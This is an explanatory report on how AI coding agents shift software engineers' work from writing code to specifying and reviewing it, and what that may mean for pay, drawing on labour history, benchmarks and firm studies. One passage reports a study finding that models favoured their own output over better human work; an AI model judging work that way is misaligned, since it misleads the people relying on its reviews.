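# Deskilling of software engineers under AI code generation, and its effect on pay and bargaining power

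## What deskilling means, and why software engineers have been well paid

Software engineers, or software developers, design, write and maintain computer programs. They held about 1.7 million jobs in the United States in 2025, and their median wage that May was $135,980 a year, compared with $50,980 for all occupations, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. Large language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text that can produce prose and code, now write much of the code that engineers used to write, so engineers spend more of their time saying what a program should do and checking what the model produces. That shift has revived a dispute about deskilling that began with factory and office work and reached programmers in the 1970s.

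### Two meanings of the word

"Deskilling" can mean a fall in the skill a job requires (job deskilling) or a fall in the skill a worker has (skill loss). Crowston and Bolici, in *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems*, review studies of both, and two of their cases show how one can happen without the other.

In an experiment by Campero and colleagues, 200 programmers wrote the code for a web page. Half used a language model, and they finished about 30 percent faster. The researchers then gave the task and the model to 50 people who were not programmers, and 95 percent of them finished in about the same time as the professionals. With the model, the task required less skill, though no programmer had forgotten how to do it. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied accountants who had lost skills themselves. Their firm relied on a software package that automated one of their processes. When the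 firm switched to a less automated package, the accountants needed their old knowledge again but no longer had it.

Job deskilling affects wages fairly directly because it widens the pool of people an employer can hire. Skill loss can go unnoticed until the tool fails or becomes unavailable.

### Braverman and Kraft

Most of the argument about job deskilling goes back to the Marxist Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). Braverman took the economic half of the case from Charles Babbage, who had studied English pin-making in 1832. If one worker makes the whole pin, the employer must hire somebody able to do the hardest step and pay that person's rate for the easy steps too. If the employer divides the steps among different workers, he can pay only for the skill each step requires. On Babbage's figures, a factory staffed entirely by all-round craftsmen would have paid more than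 twice as much for labour as one that hired separately for each step, even if the craftsmen divided the tasks in the same way and worked at the same speed.

The other half is control, because a worker who alone knows how to do the job also decides how fast to do it. Frederick Taylor, the engineer who founded "scientific management", spent twenty-six years testing ways of cutting metal and condensed the results into a slide rule. Machinists then had to follow its settings instead of their own judgment. Braverman called this the separation of conception from execution, meaning that managers plan the work and workers carry it out. Taylor wrote openly that the system would reach its full potential only when men "of smaller calibre and attainments" ran nearly all the machines.

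Braverman thought the same thing had happened to computing within a few years. In the 1940s a punched-card worker ran every machine in the room and wired its programs by hand. The computer brought a hierarchy of separate jobs, from systems analyst down to key punch operator. Early programmers had usually been analysts as well, but employers split the two jobs when they saw how much of programming was routine. Braverman believed most programmers had become coders who translated finished instructions into a computer language, a job that took a few months' training.

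US statistics still partly reflect that split. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts "computer programmers", who write and test code, separately from software developers, who also design the system. The developers' median wage is about 35 percent higher. But programmers are much better off than Braverman predicted coders would be. Their median wage was $100,390 in 2025, nearly twice the median for all workers, and the job typically requires a bachelor's degree.

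In *Pushing Professionalism*, the sociologist Philip Kraft (1974) asked why programmers had resisted deskilling for so long. He observed that programming was hard to learn and had few fixed rules that an efficiency expert could use to check it. Most managers, including former programmers, could not tell a well-written program from a bad one, so they had to accept what the programmer offered. Kraft believed that managers were responding by breaking the work into graded pieces and presenting the grades as a professional career.

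Kraft concluded in his 1977 book *Programmers and Managers* that managers were succeeding in deskilling programmers. His main evidence was structured programming, which limits programmers to a few standard logical patterns. According to *The Plot to Deskill Software Engineering*, in Communications of the ACM, he saw the same trend in the reuse of ready-made code and in "chief programmer teams", which work under one senior person like a surgical team. Joan Greenbaum, a former programmer, published a similar argument two years later.

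### Objections

In a scathing review of Kraft's book, *A book review*, Dijkstra (1978) complained that Kraft had supplied almost no evidence. Edsger Dijkstra was a computer scientist who had done much to promote structured programming. He argued that machines take over the clerical part of programming and leave the hard part. Society then asks for more ambitious programs, so the occupation as a whole needs more intellectual sophistication. If older, informally trained programmers were in trouble, he thought it was because the job had become too difficult for them. His own evidence was not much better than Kraft's, since it was largely based on the managers he had met. He also allowed that dividing up the work might let less gifted people contribute, which is close to what Babbage had recommended.

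A sales experiment by Jia and colleagues gives firmer support for the mechanism. Crowston and Bolici count it as upskilling, the opposite of job deskilling. An AI system made the opening calls and passed on only the interested customers. The top human agents were then 2.8 times as likely to make a sale as the bottom ones, because the remaining work was persuading customers and handling unexpected questions.

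Another criticism concerns what employers want. According to the summary in *Evaluation of deskilling thesis* (Thompson, 2018), Friedman, also a Marxist, held that firms get more out of workers through "responsible autonomy", which means letting staff organise their own routines and use their initiative. Kraft had already responded to a version of this argument in a 1974 essay. He cited Gerald Weinberg's claim that programmers who control their own work are markedly more efficient, and replied that managers will accept some inefficiency to keep their authority. The strength of that reply depends on how much inefficiency they will accept. A firm that depends on the quality of its software loses a lot of money when it manages its programmers badly, and Kraft did not estimate how much inefficiency such a firm would tolerate.

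Attewell (1987), in *The Deskilling Controversy*, attacked the deskilling thesis on theoretical, empirical and methodological grounds, with the computerisation of clerical work as a main case. Most measurements across the whole US workforce have found that skill changed little or rose modestly over the twentieth century. This is evidence against a general shift to unskilled work, but weaker evidence against Braverman, who thought that claim too simple, as Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman’s Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) points out. He expected employers to concentrate knowledge in a small group and strip it from a large one, which can happen while average skill holds steady or even rises.

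### What followed earlier predictions about programmers

Programmers have heard several such forecasts. High-level languages let them write in something closer to ordinary notation, which a program called a compiler translates into machine instructions. In Kraft's account, management consultants hoped that a few advanced computer scientists, working with managers or clerks, would replace most application programmers. Low-code tools, which let office staff assemble software from ready-made parts on a screen, later revived the same hope. Around 2000 the worry was offshoring to India and Pakistan, which *Letting the Computer Boys Take Over* treats as another episode in a long conflict between programmers' craft and their managers' methods.

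Employment grew through nearly all of it. Beckhusen (2016), in *Occupations in Information Technology*, counts 450,000 US workers in computer occupations in 1970 and 4.6 million in 2014. Median earnings for full-time workers outside management, in 2014 dollars, moved as follows:

| | 1970 | 2014 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Men in computer occupations | $74,180 | $80,895 |
| Men in all occupations | $55,690 | $49,150 |
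| Women in computer occupations | $57,315 | $70,385 |
| Women in all occupations | $31,770 | $39,055 |

Men in computing roughly doubled their pay lead over the average man, from 33 to 65 percent. Women in computing gained about 23 percent, the same as women overall, so their lead over the average woman did not change. The computing categories are broad and include support staff, and the mix of jobs in them changed a great deal over the 44 years.

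The narrower job of writing code did worse. In FRED's *Employed full time*, a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, the number of full-time computer programmers drops from 689,000 in 2000 to 485,000 in 2007. Nearly all of the fall came by 2003, during the collapse of the dot-com boom, which suggests that offshoring was not the main cause. The number then recovered somewhat before dropping again in 2007. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected a further 6 percent decline in programmers' jobs from 2024 to 2034, while it expects software developers' jobs to grow by 10 percent from 2025 to 2035. Some of this may reflect changes in job titles. Still, employers went on hiring people to both design and code, while the number of pure coding jobs, which Braverman and Kraft had expected most programmers to end up in, shrank.

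Communications of the ACM attributes the failure of Kraft's predictions to the growing complexity of software. That seems right as far as it goes, but tools such as compilers did lower the skill needed to write any given program. Demand for programmers did not fall as a result, because people wanted many more programs, and much harder ones. It is less certain that demand will hold up again, since a compiler only translates decisions a programmer has already made, while a language model makes some of those decisions itself.

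### What the pay has rested on

Software engineers have been well paid first because their skill is scarce. Few people could write working software without long training, and in recent economic models of expertise, the number of other people who can do a task determines its price. Between 1970 and 2014, the number of computer workers grew tenfold while their real pay rose. An increase in supply alone would have lowered pay, so employers' demand must have grown even faster, which kept the skill scarce.

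Knowing a particular firm's systems also makes a developer expensive to replace. A large program contains years of decisions that nobody wrote down, and a developer who remembers why the billing code treats one group of customers differently may fix in an hour a problem that would take a newcomer a week. Braverman noticed that office managers dreaded depending in this way on what a few clerks knew. But this knowledge is worth very little to anyone else, so an employer has little reason to pay for it unless the developer might actually leave.

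Developers' outside option, usually the best other job a worker could get by quitting, was good because programming languages and general methods carry over from one employer to the next. Many industries also employ developers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics finds 29 percent of them in computer systems design, 11 percent in finance and insurance, 10 percent in software publishing and 8 percent in manufacturing. Median pay in manufacturing, finance and systems design differs by less than $4,300, and software publishers pay about $28,000 more than any of them. A developer who leaves a bank can therefore look for work in other industries, although these figures do not measure how often developers do so. Few developers belong to unions, so their bargaining power, the ability to win better pay or conditions than the employer would otherwise give, has come mostly from individual job offers from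 other employers.

### How a code change reaches users

Suppose an online shop wants to let customers correct a delivery address after ordering. Somebody has to specify how late customers can change the address and what happens if the parcel has already left. A developer then finds the parts of the program that handle orders and writes the new code, normally in a separate copy so that the live shop is unaffected. When the code seems to work, the developer opens a pull request, a set of code changes submitted for checking before they are added to the shared program.

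Automatic tests run on the pull request, and another developer reads it and decides whether to approve it, a step called code review. The reviewer might spot that a customer could redirect a stranger's parcel by typing in a different order number, and send the code back. Once approved, the code becomes part of the shared program. Quality assurance (QA) staff, in firms that employ them, then try the feature as a careless or hostile customer would. Finally, the team releases the change, often to a small share of customers first, so that they can withdraw it if orders start to fail.

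Writing code is thus one step among several, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics does not regard it as developers' primary responsibility. Pay also differs by step when firms give the steps to different people. QA analysts and testers had a median wage of $104,300 in 2025, about 23 percent below developers.

### Assistants and agents

A coding assistant answers questions or suggests the next few lines of code while a developer writes a program. The developer accepts, edits or ignores the suggestions. Crowston and Bolici describe an experiment by Peng and colleagues in which 95 programmers wrote a simple web server. The 45 who had the assistant GitHub Copilot finished in less than half the time the others took.

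A coding agent carries out a whole programming task with little step-by-step direction. It reads the existing code, edits files, runs the tests, corrects its own mistakes and may open the pull request. With either an assistant or an agent, the person gives an instruction, judges the result, and then accepts it or tries again. An assistant's user does this many times while writing one change, whereas an agent's user may do it only once or twice, judging the finished change. Many products work in both ways, but a finding about assistants may not hold for agents.

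Newport's *Be Wary of Digital Deskilling* describes how Boris Cherny, who created the agent Claude Code at the AI company Anthropic, runs five agents at once. One may be running tests while another reorganises old code and a third drafts documentation, and Cherny moves between them, giving instructions and checking results. Newport, following Braverman, thinks that this takes much less skill than writing good code and will lead to fewer, worse-paid jobs. The essay does not measure the skill involved, and Cherny is an odd example of someone doing work that anybody could do, because he is a senior engineer who built the tool. *What do coders do after AI?* (Dash, 2026) describes a case closer to Babbage's pin factory, in which staff in lower-paid product jobs hand the coding to an AI system themselves.

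## How the work moves from writing code to specifying, reviewing and testing it

Suppose the online shop gives its address-correction feature to a coding agent. An engineer still has to say what the feature should do. On GitHub, a website where many teams store their code and discuss changes to it, they do this by writing an "issue", a short description of a task. In the workflow described in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), the engineer assigns the issue to the agent as they would to a colleague. The agent works on a temporary computer in a data centre and puts its changes in a draft pull request. The engineer gets a notification and can accept the changes or ask for revisions.

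The engineer types almost none of the code but has to write more down at the start. A longtime colleague at the shop knows that address changes are useless after four o'clock, when the warehouse prints its labels. The agent has this information only if it is in the issue or the existing code. Otherwise it will probably pick a plausible cut-off, and the engineer has to spot that guess among several hundred lines of reasonable-looking code. Final testing and release can then go ahead as before.

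Many engineers supervise the agent more closely. They run it inside their own editor, read its edits as they appear and approve them one by one, so they specify and review in small pieces all day.

Agents can also take on parts of the job other than coding. Bhati (2026), in *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle*, compares each stage before and after:

| Stage | Before agents | With agents |
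| --- | --- | --- |
| Requirements | An analyst writes the specification | A person states the intent and an agent drafts the specification |
| Design | An architect produces the design | Agents propose and criticise designs, and a person chooses |
| Coding | Engineers write the code file by file | Agents write it and a person reviews it |
| Testing | QA staff write and run the tests | Agents write the tests and run them in isolation |
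| Release | Staff release the change by hand or by script | An agent runs the checks and a person approves |
| Maintenance | Staff on call fix faults | Agents sort the faults and write repairs |

Bhati based this table partly on industry frameworks, so it describes an emerging model more than what the average firm does. In the right-hand column, the person mostly states, chooses, reviews and approves.

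### What agents can do in late 2026

How much reviewing people still have to do depends on how often the agent gets things right. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with a "time horizon", the length of task a model completes successfully half the time, based on how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the longest horizon of any public model at 27 hours, on a new and harder set of tasks. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. They estimate that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

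Twenty-seven hours is more than three working days, which would be enough time to build many ordinary features. But when a model succeeds only half the time, somebody has to find out which attempts failed.

The exact length of the time horizons is also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

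Training by trial and reward works best where a computer can check the answer, as it can for much coding. METR's update also included tasks that depend on judgment, and models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful.

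*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on work inside those companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam chose to extrapolate these estimates from a general index of model ability, so the ratios do not measure an error in METR's results. They suggest, however, that real work is much messier than benchmark tasks.

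FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, comes closer to testing what an engineer wants to know, which is whether the code is good enough to merge. More than 20 developers who maintain open-source projects wrote the tasks and spent over 40 hours on each (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). They also wrote the marking criteria. Some criteria are "blockers", which check for faults that would make a maintainer refuse the change, and a solution that fails any blocker scores zero.

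In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a harder version from October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 45.5 percent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8 percent, and the next model scored 28.6 percent. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1 percent for its newer Claude Fable 5.2. A solution that clears every blocker can still lose marks on other criteria, so these scores do not measure the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. The share that clears every blocker is at least as high as the score, and probably higher.

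The models tend to fail on requirements that nobody wrote in the request. Cognition's examples include reusing code the project already has, following its conventions and writing tests that catch bugs. A thorough developer who is asked to fix a bug in one place also fixes the same bug in parallel code. In the shop's case, an agent might add the new address check to the website but not to the phone app.

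The standard is demanding. In 80 percent of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project accepted, partly because the audits found cases that the original missed. Some of the human contributions to these projects might therefore have failed too. But agents did no better on a test that uses private company code. In Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), the leading agent, which ran on Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded in 38.8 percent of its attempts at work such as billing and tax calculation. That test has only ten tasks, so the figure is rough.

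### More code, but not much more finished software

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) is the largest study of what happens inside companies. It uses data from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the activity of engineering teams. The data cover 718 firms, about 700,000 workers and about 300 million work events from January 2021 to March 2026. An event might be a code change on GitHub, a task in the task tracker Jira or a calendar meeting. The data also record use of GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code.

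Firms adopted these tools at different times. That allowed Chen and Stratton to use difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change over time at firms that had adopted with the change at firms that adopted later or never. They ran it separately for assistants and agents:

| Measure | Effect of assistants | Effect of agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code added | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
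| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Tasks and projects finished | Small rise (not significant) | Small rise (not significant) |

Chen and Stratton measured finished output by counting Jira issues, which a team closes once the work is live, and "epics", which are whole features or projects. They can rule out a rise of more than 12 percent with agents. A simple count would miss a rise in output if each issue had come to include more work, so they trained a model to predict how long each issue would take an engineer. The average predicted time did not change.

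Code review did change after firms adopted agents. Reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. Chen and Stratton conclude that review had become the bottleneck.

They found no significant effect on employment either. For agents, they can rule out a fall of more than 2.9 percent in a firm's total workforce, but for its engineers they can rule out only a fall of more than 13.8 percent. The engineer estimate is therefore consistent with a firm losing a tenth of its engineers because of agents.

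The method assumes that early and late adopters would otherwise have developed in the same way. Chen and Stratton argue that security checks, legal approval and trials delay adoption by different amounts for reasons mostly unrelated to a firm's growth. That is plausible, though a firm with a lot of urgent work might push its approvals through faster. The estimates average over everyone at a firm, including engineers who hardly used the tools. The data stop in March 2026, before the strongest current agents came out.

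Demirer and colleagues instead followed more than 100,000 individual developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who took up an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools privately. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, produced 17.3 times as many lines of code. They made 2.8 times as many commits and 2.5 times as many pull requests, but worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and put out 1.3 times as many releases.

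These effects are far larger than Chen and Stratton's. One likely reason is that all the developers had adopted the tools, whereas a firm's average includes reluctant colleagues. Public GitHub projects also differ from company software, and many don't require anyone to approve a change. But in both studies, the gain shrinks as the code gets closer to reaching users. Demirer and colleagues also found that new apps had become more common on most of the four app marketplaces they examined since mid-2025, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen on any of them.

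*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) cites similar company data from more than 10,000 developers, in which a 98 percent increase in merged pull requests accompanied a 91 percent increase in review time, while the organisations delivered no more than before. This is a correlation, and Farrag reports it second-hand, so it adds less than the other two studies.

Besides a review bottleneck, another possible explanation is that teams may be spending the time they save on improving the software, which a count of finished tasks would hardly register. In 25 interviews at the Swedish manufacturer Husqvarna for *Redefining the Developer Role* (Falck and Sundell, 2026), most participants said AI saved them time, but that they mostly used that time to raise quality. Higher standards could also partly explain the longer reviews with more comments. The rise in required revisions fits the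 bottleneck better, since it means that more of the submitted code was not ready.

### How review becomes the bottleneck

A large gain in coding speed can produce only a small gain overall. In a hypothetical example, a feature takes 100 hours, including 40 of coding and 15 of review. Agents halve the coding time, but review rises to 25 hours because reviewers have more code to check and did not see anyone write it. If the other work is unchanged, the feature still takes 90 hours.

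| Stage | Hours before | Hours with agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specifying and design | 20 | 20 |
| Coding | 40 | 20 |
| Code review | 15 | 25 |
| Testing and release | 25 | 25 |
| Total | 100 | 90 |

Coding takes half as long, but the whole feature takes only 10 percent less time. Review grows from 15 to 28 percent of the work and now takes more hours than coding.

The result can be worse if only some people may approve changes. Say the team's senior developers have 150 hours a month for review, which was enough for ten features before agents but is now enough for six. Unreviewed pull requests then pile up while other developers have time to spare. The team can avoid this by letting more people review, or by having senior developers write less code. Either way, the firm gets more software from the 20 hours saved on coding only if developers spend them on other work.

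Demirer and colleagues have a formal version of this. They treat software production as a chain of stages, each of which combines what comes from the stage before with fresh human effort. Suppose AI multiplies the incoming code by A while human effort at the next stage stays the same. Output at that stage then grows by a factor of

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

θ is the weight of the incoming code in that stage's output. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra code can make up for a lack of human effort. Plenty of code can largely replace scarce reviewing when σ is above 1, but mostly cannot when it is below 1. The estimated σ is 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3.

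With θ set at one half for illustration, doubling the code raises the next stage's output by 21 percent, while an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26 percent. Most of the possible gain therefore comes from the first doubling, and a faster coding agent adds little after that.

The formula holds human effort fixed, which Demirer and colleagues admit is a big simplification. Engineers who spend less time coding can spend more on review, and that shift is largely how the job is changing. In the model, a tool is also worth more the later in the chain it enters, because fewer human stages come after it. So firms that already have fast coding agents have good reason to automate review next.

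### How developers divide their hours

Few figures for 2026 show how developers spend their time. The big data sets mostly record events. GitHub, for example, records when someone opened a pull request and when someone approved it, but the interval includes the time the request sat unread. A longer interval may therefore mean that reviewers spent more time reading or only that the request waited longer.

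The most direct figure comes from Josh King, chief technology officer of the AI firm &above, who told the trade publication LeadDev that review is now about half of a developer's job. King's firm had gone from three or four open pull requests on a project to more than 20. Half is well above the 28 percent in the example, but it is one manager's estimate from a company that works with AI, and it should not be taken as representative of the whole industry.

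Falck and Sundell asked Husqvarna's developers how they saw their role. Their main role had shifted from coder to code reviewer and software architect, and they were taking over duties from product owners and project managers, the people who decide what a team builds and when. Several groups still differed, with those who program the electronics inside machines slower to take up AI. Participants also said that the main difficulty was now deciding what to build, rather than how to build it.

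Self-reports like these are better evidence of what people do than of how long it takes. In a 2025 METR trial, which Farrag describes, 16 experienced open-source developers expected AI tools to make them 24 percent faster. The tools made them 19 percent slower, yet afterwards they still believed they had been faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown probably no longer holds, but developers may well still misjudge their own speed.

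### Whether deciding and delivering can resist automation

If agents keep improving, they might take over review and testing too, and the shift would be only a step towards needing far fewer engineers. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue against this in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*. They describe software development as a sandwich of deciding, executing and delivering, in which AI compresses the middle layer. They think more capable models alone will not be enough to automate the outer two.

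They argue in part that AI has not caused mass layoffs. When the payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, its founder Jack Dorsey credited AI, but Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. New York State asks companies that file notice of mass layoffs to tick a box if AI was involved. By late May 2026, one company had done so, the coffee firm Nespresso, for 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers.

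This is fairly weak evidence about the sandwich. Companies may prefer not to tick the box, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that AI reduces employment mainly through slower hiring. A firm could also automate much of its deciding and delivering and keep its staff, if it wanted enough new software. The shrinking gains measured by Chen and Stratton and by Demirer and colleagues are better evidence, because they show that the stages done by humans limit output. But both studied tools that mostly wrote code, so their results cannot show what happens when agents do the later stages too.

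Some delivery work already looks open to automation. While Cognition was checking its benchmark, an AI agent found a security hole in code that a project's maintainers had accepted, and people confirmed the flaw. So an AI reviewer can catch things that human reviewers miss. Researchers also expect better AI to relieve the bottlenecks, according to Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* for MIT Sloan.

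A harder problem is that an agent can misunderstand the task and then write tests based on the same misunderstanding. If the shop's agent assumes that customers may change an address until the parcel leaves, it will write a test that changes one at half past four. The test will pass, even though the label is already on the box. A second agent that reads the same issue may well agree with the first. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and found that they preferred their own output to better work by people. This bias would make them less reliable reviewers, but the tasks were mostly research and not code review, so it is uncertain how strongly the finding applies to pull requests.

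If AI cut review in the earlier example from 25 hours to 10, and testing and release from 25 to 10, the feature would take 60 hours. That would save much more time than agents did by coding alone, and all of the saving would come from the layer that Narayanan and Kapoor call delivery.

Approval would be the only part of delivery left to people. In Bhati's scheme, a person still signs off each release, and someone has to answer for it if customers' parcels go to strangers. The firm sets this sign-off requirement and can relax it. It might let agents merge a change to a button's colour on their own long before it lets them change the payments code. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a better model does not by itself remove such a rule. But every month in which the agents' changes cause no trouble makes it harder to justify paying someone to read them, so this part of their argument seems weaker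 to me than the part about deciding.

Deciding is harder to automate because the necessary facts are often not in the code. No agent can find the warehouse's four o'clock deadline in a repository that never mentions it. METR's results on judgment tasks also suggest that deciding is harder to automate. Still, the strongest models are getting better at inferring unstated requirements. When Cognition made its benchmark harder by giving these requirements more weight, Claude Opus 5.5's score fell only from 54.6 to 45.5 percent, while that of the Chinese model Kimi K3 fell from 44.2 to 17.7 percent. But working out that a bug needs fixing in two places is a much smaller decision than choosing which product to build.

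Even if people still make the decisions, they need not be engineers. Husqvarna's developers were taking on the work of product owners, while in the case Dash describes, product staff handed the coding to an AI system themselves. Developers and product staff can both now write the issue about delivery addresses. Engineers have the advantage when someone must also judge whether the resulting code is safe to merge, but that advantage shrinks as automated review improves.

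## How automating part of a job can raise or lower its pay

If product staff can write the issue about delivery addresses as well as a developer can, the online shop has more people to choose from and may stop paying a developer's salary for the job. But if someone still has to notice that the agent's code lets a customer redirect a stranger's parcel, the shop depends on that person more than before, because she is now responsible for much more code. Economic theory allows for either outcome. Pay depends on how hard the remaining work is, how much more software people want when it gets cheaper, and how easily the employer and the worker could each do without the other.

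### Which tasks the machine takes

Economists often treat a job as a set of tasks. In the framework that *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) sets out, automation moves some tasks from workers to machines, while new technology also creates tasks that nobody did before. Workers gain or lose according to the balance. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that it also matters which tasks go. They start with two kinds of clerk:

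| | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Real hourly pay in 1980 | Real hourly pay in 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bookkeepers, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Computers took over routine work from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. The accounting clerks lost mostly basic bookkeeping and were left with solving problems and making decisions that required training. Their pay rose by 39 percent, while nearly a third of their jobs disappeared. Inventory clerks had needed some specialised knowledge to compute prices and check stock against specifications. Once computers did that, the clerks mostly counted, stocked and weighed goods. Their number nearly tripled and their pay fell by 13 percent.

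This pattern follows from two assumptions that Autor and Thompson make. The first is that expertise, the ability to do tasks that most workers cannot do without training, can be ranked on a single scale, so a worker can do any task at or below her own level and none above it. The second is that each occupation is a bundle of tasks, so anyone who holds the job must be able to do every task in it that machines don't do.

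In a simple example, ten workers have expertise levels from 1 to 10, and a job combines tasks at levels 2, 5 and 8. Only the three workers at levels 8, 9 and 10 can do the job. If a machine takes over the level-8 task, the six workers at level 5 and above qualify, and the extra competition lowers the pay. If the machine takes over the level-2 task instead, only the same three workers qualify. They spend all their time on the harder tasks and produce more, and they earn more because no new workers can compete with them.

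In the formal version, a worker's expertise e lies between 0 and 1, and φ is the level of the hardest task in an occupation. Machines can do every expert task up to a level I. A worker can hold the job if

max(e, I) ≥ φ,

which means that either her own expertise or the machines' reach extends to the hardest task. Every occupation also keeps some generic tasks that anyone can do and that no machine can.

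Autor and Thompson then let I rise. While I is below φ, the occupation's pay goes up, because machines do more of its easier tasks and the workers concentrate on the rest. When I reaches φ, pay drops at once to the level of jobs that anyone can do, and people from those jobs move in. So steady improvement in one technology can raise an occupation's pay for years and then suddenly cut it. If developers' pay were rising now, we could not tell from that alone whether it will rise or fall when agents get better at review.

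### The test on 303 occupations

Autor and Thompson looked at how US government descriptions of the tasks in 303 occupations changed between 1977 and 2018, and compared those changes with pay and employment from 1980 to 2018. They scored each task's expertise by how rare and specialised the words in its description are, on the theory that experts use words other people rarely encounter. They matched tasks by meaning to see which had disappeared, survived or appeared.

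When an occupation's average expertise rose by a tenth of a standard deviation in a decade, its pay rose by about 1.8 percent and its employment fell by about 5 percent, relative to other occupations. The number of tasks had a separate effect, with 10 percent more tasks accompanied by about 3 percent higher pay and 14 percent more employment. A theory that only counts tasks would not predict that pay and employment move in opposite directions when expertise changes.

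These are correlations, so Autor and Thompson also predicted how each occupation's expertise would have changed if it had lost all the routine tasks it had in 1977. The predictions can differ widely even for similar jobs. In 1980, accounting clerks were at the 28th percentile of wages and payroll clerks at the 33rd. According to Autor and Thompson's (2026) lecture slides, also called *Expertise*, losing all routine tasks would have raised the accounting clerks' expertise by about two standard deviations and lowered the payroll clerks' by about as much. Across the occupations, pay moved in the predicted direction. Employment clearly did so only after they excluded four occupations that had lost most of their jobs, including telephone operators.

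Changes in expertise have a fairly small effect on pay compared with other factors, and by themselves account for less than 4 percent of the variation in pay changes between occupations. An occupation's average pay can also fall without anyone taking a pay cut, because lower-paid people enter it, and the data are not precise enough to separate this from actual pay cuts.

### Coding as the hard part or the easy part

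The model's prediction for developers depends on how hard coding is compared with their other tasks. If coding is the hardest, an agent that takes it over leaves the developer to describe the feature, try it out and report what went wrong. Testers and product staff already do this kind of work, so they could take the job, and developers' pay would fall towards theirs. The 23 percent gap between developers' and testers' median wages gives a rough idea of how far developers' pay could fall, although testers' pay would probably change too.

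If coding is the easier part of the job, and the hardest tasks are deciding how the system should fit together and judging whether a change is safe, an agent that writes the code leaves the developer with only the hard tasks. She completes more features than before, and a product manager who cannot see the flaw in the parcel feature still cannot replace her.

| | Coding was the hardest task | Coding was one of the easier tasks |
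| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardest task left | Describing and trying out the feature | Designing the system and judging the code |
| People who can do the job | Developers, testers and product staff | Experienced developers |
| Pay | Falls | Rises |
| Employment | Rises | Falls relative to other occupations |

Both versions have some support. Campero and colleagues' web-page experiment with non-programmers fits the first version, though a web page is a small program that does little harm if it goes wrong. In Cognition's benchmark, agents failed on unwritten requirements, which fits the second version because somebody has to notice those failures.

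Autor and Thompson's word scores cannot easily settle the matter because, as they point out, the scores understate expertise in technical jobs whose tasks people describe in ordinary words such as "analyze", "test" and "develop". Much of what developers do after the agent has finished is described in similar words.

The employment effects in the slides are much larger than the pay effects. Proofreaders, whose job resembles reviewing an agent's code, lost many of their easier tasks. Their pay rose by 44 percent between 1980 and 2018, compared with 20 percent in other occupations, but 60 percent of the jobs disappeared. Satellite navigation made taxi drivers' knowledge of local streets much less valuable, as Thompson explains in MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*. Unlike proofreading, taxi driving gained jobs, with employment 40 percent above its 1980 level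 in 2000 and 249 percent above it in 2018. Drivers' pay rose by 16 percent from 1980 to 2018, only a little less than pay elsewhere. Navigation cannot explain all of the extra jobs, because ride-hailing apps arrived in the same years. Still, the case suggests that even a large influx of workers need not make pay collapse as abruptly as it does in the model.

The model assumes that everyone in an occupation does the whole bundle of tasks, which fits software poorly. Firms often give junior developers small, well-specified changes and leave the design decisions to senior developers. Coding is then the hard part of a junior's job but the easy part of a senior's. The same agent could therefore raise a senior developer's pay and lower the value of a junior's skills.

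Junior developers could also fare worse than the model allows. In the model, when a machine takes over the expert part of a job, less expert people come in to do the remaining work. But if an AI agent does nearly all of a junior developer's tasks, little work remains. Telephone operators were in roughly that position, and they are among the four occupations that Autor and Thompson had to drop. Hiring records can show whether firms are opening developers' jobs to people with less training or just hiring fewer juniors.

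### Making a task easier without taking it over

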